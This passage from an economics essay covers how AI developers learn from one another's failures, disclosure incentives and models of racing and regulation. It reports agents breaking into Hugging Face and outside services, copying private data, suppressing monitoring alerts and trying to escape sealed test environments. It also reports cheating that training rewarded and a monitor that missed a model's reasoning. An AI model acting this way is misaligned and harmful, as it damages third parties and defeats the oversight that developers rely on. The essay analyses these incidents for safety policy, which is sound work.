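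Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Next Web points out that this duty applies once a model is on the market, and that the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. But agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI did release, also copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so the duty might cover that part of the incident. Even then, a report would help other developers only if the AI Office shared the lesson with them.

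### Public failures, hidden use

These reports describe failures but seldom include how often the models ran under the same conditions without failing. This resembles the game in which agents see one another's breakdowns but not one another's usage, except that some breakdowns are also hidden here.

Anthropic reported that its first search covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. This ratio is little help in judging how Claude behaves when it reaches the internet, because the total includes runs in which it never did. To judge the danger, another developer would need to know how many runs had an open connection and how many of those ended without harm. The first search also missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which was the fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more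 closely, and found no further case as severe.

Developers can learn more from the conditions in which another company's model failed than from how often it failed. OpenAI's agents were working on 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved exercises made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. Several of Anthropic's incidents also began when Claude couldn't reach the target of its exercise. Both companies' experience suggests that a capable model given an impossible task may look for a way round the rules. Other developers can check their own tests for such tasks without knowing anything about OpenAI's or Anthropic's models.

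### How far a lesson carries over

In most theoretical models, the risky arm is of the same type for every agent, so one agent's conclusive failure shows that the arm is bad for all of them. But AI models differ in training and safeguards. Suppose each of two companies' models has a 20% chance of a dangerous tendency. With probability c, the models share whatever determines this, so either both have the tendency or neither does. Otherwise, they are independent. If one company finds the tendency in its model, the chance that the other company's model has it too rises to c + 0.2(1 − c). At c = 0.3, this is 44%, more than double the original 20% but still far from certain.

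A testing fault carries over almost completely between companies that use the same supplier. All four Claude incidents occurred in evaluations built by one partner, which had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats them as a supply-chain problem rather than four independent model failures. A developer that used the same evaluations could learn from the mistake just by checking the connection.

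The open internet connection does not explain what the models did with it. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google show that models from three companies could attack real systems during tests, but not how common this was, because a run in which a model detected that it was online and stopped would have attracted little attention.

Anthropic tested more directly whether OpenAI's failure would recur in Claude. It built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the model had a task it could not complete honestly and could find notes from other agents on how to cheat. It also simulated a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and, separately, ordinary programming work that a model couldn't finish without leaving its sealed environment. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

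| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sealed environment | Attack on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
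| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

None of the eight models repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating repeated it in 38% of runs. OpenAI had found that its own training sometimes rewarded cheating, and suggested that this might have contributed to the attack. Anthropic's result supports that explanation in another company's model. Companies seem more likely to share the cause than the behaviour, so a rival would learn more by checking what its training rewards than by testing whether its current model would attack Hugging Face.

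The other two columns show how much models from a single company can differ. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its environment most often, but four of the other seven models committed severely harmful acts more often in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet it acted harmfully in a third of the hacking runs. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and some models correctly concluded that they were in a simulation.

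Safeguards may not carry over either. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though it had improved the system with the benefit of hindsight. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. Another Anthropic safeguard, which checks each action before a model carries it out, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in a separate incident.

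Developers can also learn the wrong lesson from the first account of a failure. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. After further tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. A developer that relied on the July account might have closed its internet connections without changing its training. Anthropic says it limited the first analysis so it could disclose the incidents quickly.

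### Reasons to keep quiet

A company that discloses a failure may give evidence to people who want to sue it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its model development and testing. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its published reports as proof of its transparency.

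Silence is also risky for OpenAI, because Bonta's suit accuses the company of a lack of transparency. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that 15 states were demanding more openness from the company. The California suit came too late to explain the delays earlier in the year. Its effect on future disclosures will depend partly on whether courts count prompt reporting in a company's favour.

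Competing AI developers have mixed incentives to share what they learn from failures. A company that explains how a failure arose may have to reveal something about how it trains its models, and OpenAI says its response to the attack significantly delayed its research. In Akcigit and Liu's race, a firm gains when its rival repeats a failed line of research. An AI developer has less to gain from a rival's break-in, because the public and regulators may hold it against the whole industry. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company against the California suit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

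Some secrecy protects the victims. Anthropic withheld most of its records of the incidents to avoid exposing the organisations involved. OpenAI did not at first name the four outside services its models had entered (Fortune, 2026), although the technology company Modal Labs came forward itself. Antitrust law may also hinder private agreements between rivals, such as a joint halt to certain tests, but it is less likely to prevent a company from publishing its own failures.

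An outside investigator can examine material that a company won't show its rivals. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face attack and published their findings on 26 August. METR has since signed an agreement with Anthropic that gives it wide access to records for an initial eight weeks and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it. METR can now compare failures at two competitors, much as Akcigit and Liu's mediator receives results that firms would not give each other. Unlike that mediator, METR depends on the companies agreeing to give it access.

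## Whether AI developers deploy too cautiously or too recklessly

The breakdown model implies that AI developers deploy too cautiously. With r = λ = h = 1 and s = 1/2, two developers who see each other's failures start using the risky arm when the probability q that it is bad is at most 0.716. A planner acting for both would start at 0.75 and have them deploy faster until q fell to 0.6. But the model makes three assumptions that are doubtful for AI: that a failure harms only the developer responsible, that everyone survives it, and that nobody gains by deploying first.

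Keller and Rady kept these assumptions. The calculations below for harm to outsiders and for fatal failures extend their model and do not come from their paper.

### Harm to outsiders

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no part in the test. Suppose each failure costs outsiders an amount e, on top of the developer's own loss h. A planner who counts outsiders starts only if q is at most

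(r + Nλ)s / ((r(h + e) + Ns)λ).

For two developers, the planner's threshold is 1.5/(2 + e). The developers don't bear the outside harm e, so they still start trials at 0.716. The planner's threshold falls to 0.716 when e is about 0.095. Therefore, when outside harm exceeds about a tenth of a developer's own loss, the developers experiment too much, rather than too little, at the point where trials begin.

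Developers can also be both too reckless and too cautious in the same game, depending on q. If e is 0.25, the planner starts deploying only when q is at most 0.667. Developers run trials that the planner would forbid when q is between 0.667 and 0.716, but they hold back to learn from each other when q is between 0.6 and 0.667, where the planner would have both deploy fully. Once e exceeds 0.5, the planner's threshold is below 0.6, and developers can only err by deploying too much. At e = 4, for example, the planner would start only if q were at most 0.25, while the developers would deploy fully at 0.6.

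In a larger group, harm to outsiders has to be greater before developers go from too cautious to too reckless. Ten developers start at 0.75, while a planner acting for them and ignoring outsiders starts at 0.917. The two figures become equal when harm to outsiders reaches about 1.3 times a developer's own loss.

Outsiders also gain from AI, which makes it more likely that developers deploy too little. Suppose each developer's deployment is worth 0.1 per unit of time to its customers beyond what they pay, a fifth of what the safe arm costs a developer. With two developers, the level of harm above which they deploy too much rather than too little then rises from about 0.1 to 0.3.

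Making developers pay for the harm would correct their recklessness but bring back the free-riding. If the harm e is 1 and courts charge developers for all of it, each failure costs a developer 2. The planner's threshold is then 0.5 and a lone developer's is 0.4. Two developers start between these figures, which is again too cautious. For them to start at the planner's threshold, courts would have to charge between half the harm and all of it.

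### A failure that nobody survives

In the breakdown model, everyone drops a bad arm after its first failure, which is why a planner for a large group accepts so much risk. Suppose instead that the first failure leaves every developer with a cost of L per unit of time for ever, whoever caused it. If all N developers deploy, each has an expected cost of q × Nλ/(r + Nλ) × L. This is less than s, the cost of never deploying, only if q is below

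s(r + Nλ) / (NλL).

The table uses L = 10, twenty times the cost of the safe arm.

| Number of developers | Planner starts at q up to, if failures are survivable | Planner starts at q up to, if the first failure is fatal | All deploying is an equilibrium at q up to, if the first failure is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.055 | 0.550 |

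Adding developers makes a risk more acceptable if they can survive a failure and learn from it, but less acceptable if the failure would be fatal, because then nobody can use the information and having more developers brings the disaster sooner.

The last column shows that developers can be too reckless here even if they harm no outsiders and win no prize. A developer that deploys saves s for itself but puts all the others at risk. If the others are deploying, it can't escape the danger by holding back. Deployment by every developer is therefore an equilibrium up to s(r + Nλ)/(λL), which is N times the planner's threshold.

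With two developers and q = 0.12, each has a loss of 0.5 if neither ever deploys and an expected loss of 0.8 if both do. A developer that deploys alone has an expected loss of 0.6, and one that holds back while the other deploys has an expected loss of 1.07. Each does better by matching the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pair of outcomes when firms choose how fast to develop. Two firms each raise their capability at a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which might represent progress in research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate g below 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can occur that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its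 rival's.

Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and disasters above it come at a constant rate λ. If they pace, they rise with the threshold and take no risk. As a multiple of current profit, this is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each. Racing together at full speed is worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). With r = 3, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, pacing is worth 0.40. If λ is 0.7, racing is worth 0.37, so both firms would be better off pacing together. Racing is still an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone loses ground while its rival still takes them both above the threshold.

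Only racing is stable if λ is below (1 − g)(α − β) (0.5 here). Both racing and pacing are stable if λ is between 0.5 and (1 − g)α (1 here). Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would rather stay for a while at the threshold, where it is safe until its rival catches up. Below 0.5, the two firms would also race if they decided together, so racing is reckless only if the disaster hurts someone else. Fudenberg and Koh leave out such losses, and note that taking them into account would make it easier for firms to pace.

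Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm whose internal progress becomes visible only when it releases a model can build a lead before its rival responds. In this example, pacing breaks down if the lag exceeds about 0.2 units of time, a seventh of the average wait for a disaster in a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal models, such as METR, could shorten the lag. They also cite Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), who model how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

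Nobody in Fudenberg and Koh's model learns anything from a trial. Safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, and everyone knows where the threshold is. The model therefore helps explain how the fear of being overtaken affects deployment, but it leaves out the reason for deploying too little, which is the incentive to wait and learn from other firms' trials.

### How much a prize speeds up development

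In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds a prize for commercial leadership and tries to measure its effect. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Gan's analysis covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. In the calibrated model, slower development lowers the risk of catastrophe because it gives safety research more time.

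Gan compares what a month of delay does for a lab with what it does for the industry. Let V be the fall in the total hazard from one more month, which is close to the fall in the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. The industry as a whole should accept the month if V exceeds the monthly discount rate r. A lab gets the same discounting benefit from speed but bears only 1/N of the hazard it adds, and it also improves its chance of the prize. It accepts the month only if

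V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, π at 0.5 and κ at 0.075, so that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. The industry's hurdle is then 0.25% a month and a racing lab's is 8.3%.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
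|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate labs, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The model therefore can't show that labs race, only how strong the prize motive must be if they do. The 69 months are a result, but they depend on the assumption that no earnings count until the period ends. With so little reason to hurry, labs almost stop capability research, which a real industry with customers and debts would probably not do.

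The prize's contribution to the gap in risk between the race and the common rule is also uncertain. If Gan removes the prize first, 91% of the gap disappears. If he first makes each lab count all the hazard its own research adds, removing the prize closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, but it falls to 44% if the starting risk is 25% rather than 75%.

The race is faster with more labs. Each lab spends 11% of its computing power on capability research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most the model allows, when there are four. In the breakdown model, by contrast, each developer waits more for the others as the group grows. Restraint by a single lab helps a little. If one of three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

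### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that a prize for deploying first can lead companies to deploy even when they expect to lose by it. Suppose deployment costs 10, and a well-behaved system is worth 30 to the first company that deploys one and nothing to its rival. The system has an 80% chance of behaving well. If it misbehaves, the resulting catastrophe costs each company 100.

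The first company to deploy has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −6. Its rival's is −20, because it suffers the catastrophe too. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Each company bears the same expected loss of 20 from a catastrophe whichever of them deploys, so it will deploy as soon as the system is worth 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. Without a rival, it would wait until the system was worth 37.5, and a planner acting for both companies would wait until it was worth 62.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the suicide region.

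A company that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70% chance of behaving well, its expected loss from going second is 30, the same as its loss from deploying a worthless system itself.

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that if a company waits, its rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same risk, even though in his model more time for safety research makes a good outcome more likely. If waiting gave the rival time to raise the chance of good behaviour to 95%, the company would expect to lose 5 by going second rather than 6 by going first, so it would wait. The size of the catastrophe would then matter again, since a worse one would make the extra time more valuable. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which companies that have not yet begun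 to race can sustain mutual restraint if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first.

Tan proposes two ways to make companies wait for the planner's threshold. A regulator could require a deposit of twice the catastrophe's cost to one company, here 200, which a company would forfeit by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. Alternatively, the winner could give its rival part of the prize; in the example, a 40% share is enough. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller one would still raise the threshold.

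He also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise the companies' estimate of a harm that cancels out. His prediction overlooks what companies can learn from a failure. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records and find faults it could correct. Such warnings improve the chance of a good outcome, and that chance does not cancel out.

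### Sharing failures and sharing capabilities

Publishing how a model failed affects a race between AI developers differently from publishing how to make a model more capable.

Sharing failures makes developers more willing to deploy. In the breakdown model, two developers who can't see each other's failures or usage each start deploying at q = 0.667, while two who can see both start at 0.716. Sharing therefore exposes outsiders to a risk they would not otherwise have faced when q is between these values, but protects them when q is lower. At q = 0.6, both developers deploy fully in either case, but with sharing, one failure stops both, whereas without it each stops only after its own failure. Sharing cuts the expected discounted harm to outsiders by a third in this case. These figures also come from an extension of Keller and Rady's model.

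Gan finds a similar offset when safety research becomes more productive, as it might if labs shared their findings. If labs gained 25% more safety knowledge per month and kept their pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The same happens if labs do more safety work. If all three raised safety's share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, they would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would fall to 54%. A common rule with the same safety effort would lower it to 4%. Gan uses this result to criticise the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed.

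In Gan's model, labs have no reason to race if they all publish their capability findings at once, because they advance together and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also adds to a danger that all of them face in full, so each chooses the pace that a common rule would set. Gan assumes that research has no cost of its own. If it did, labs would presumably leave it to one another, and this free-riding could slow them further.

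The result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that holds back its best work can still win the prize. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings, and people who might misuse them. Publishing how well a model performs, as Fudenberg and Koh recommend, has these drawbacks to a lesser degree because it lets rivals see a lead without helping them close it.

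### Falling behind in an experiment

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. It analysed the choices of 338 people matched in pairs online. In each round, a player chose safe or unsafe development. The unsafe choice earned 1.4 points more, whatever the other player did, and moved the player 1.5 steps forward instead of one. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

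A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 61 each if the maximum was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%.

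Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted fewer unsafe choices at 90% than at 60%, and fewer from people who disliked risk, but the data supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that, when the race was level and a player had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the other player had just made one. This fits the theory of races in which each side's restraint depends on the other's.

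The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. The estimates show no such effect after a player's own unsafe choice. There is also a simpler explanation than fear. Under the rules, only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points each round at no risk.

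The experiment also leaves out the main reason for caution in the breakdown model, which is that players can learn about the risk by watching each other. The players in the experiment knew the risk from the start.

### Testing too little and releasing too soon

The case that developers deploy too cautiously is strongest when a developer bears most of the losses from a failure, can recover from them, and gains little by being first. A company that tries a new model on its own accounts might fit this description, since it loses money if the model makes mistakes, while other companies learn from the result for free. Deployment can also be too slow when customers would benefit greatly and the developer can charge them for only part of the benefit.

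The case that developers are too reckless rests on weaker assumptions than the case that they are too cautious. Modest harm to outsiders is enough when there are few developers, and a fatal risk is enough even if harm to outsiders is ignored. A prize makes recklessness more likely. In races without a catastrophe, firms did too much research only if losing left them worse off than before, but in the models of Gan and Tan, the prize speeds companies up even though a company that merely misses the prize loses nothing it already had. For the most capable general-purpose models, where only a few companies compete and a failure can reach anyone on the internet, the conditions for recklessness probably hold more often than those for excessive caution.

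A company can be both too cautious and too reckless, because testing a model and releasing it are separate decisions. In the bandit models, using the risky arm produces income and information together. An AI developer can test a model in a sealed environment, which wins no customers but produces evidence that would help rivals. Free-riding discourages such tests, while the prize for being first encourages an early release. The company may therefore test too little and release too soon. This assumes that the environment is sealed, which it was not in several of the incidents of 2026.

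### Regulating while still learning

How long a regulator should hold back a new technology depends on whether anyone can learn about it without using it. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) contrasts two earlier policy models on this point. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the technology's harms at a pace that companies and regulators do not affect. In Joshua Gans's (2024) model, society learns about them only if someone adopts the technology.

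In the breakdown model with two developers and no other source of information, the planner starts at q = 0.75. Suppose independent research would also reveal whether the arm is good or bad, and would take as long on average as a bad arm takes to fail when one developer uses it. The planner would then start only at q = 0.667, because waiting would also produce information. This calculation also goes beyond Keller and Rady's paper. The case for delay is therefore stronger for dangers that researchers can study before deployment than for those that appear only in use.

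Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who doesn't know what a developer will learn, or how fast. The developer learns privately as the technology advances, and it wants to go further than the regulator does, perhaps because it ignores harm to others. They find that the policy that does best in the worst case, across all the ways the developer might learn, is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development up to a certain level, and a ban beyond that level.

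Below the limit, the developer faces no further tax, so it can respond fully to bad news. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator would want it to stop as well. The limit is necessary because good news can be misleading. Suppose the regulator instead taxed each additional unit of development. In the worst case, the developer would learn nothing at first and then, as long as no disaster occurred, become just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, even though the regulator would already have stopped given the same beliefs. This is the growing confidence of the breakdown model, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that it can make the regulator's losses arbitrarily large.

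If the regulator learns too, it should raise or lower the limit as its own belief changes, and for no other reason. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare this with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision and with lighter rules. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up such sandboxes for AI. A regulator can adjust the limit well only if it has the expertise to judge the evidence itself.

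The model has a single developer, so it includes neither free-riding nor a race. With several developers, a common limit would also prevent any of them from getting far ahead, which would weaken the prize motive. The fee would work less well, because a developer that can see the others' results for free has a reason to let them pay it first.
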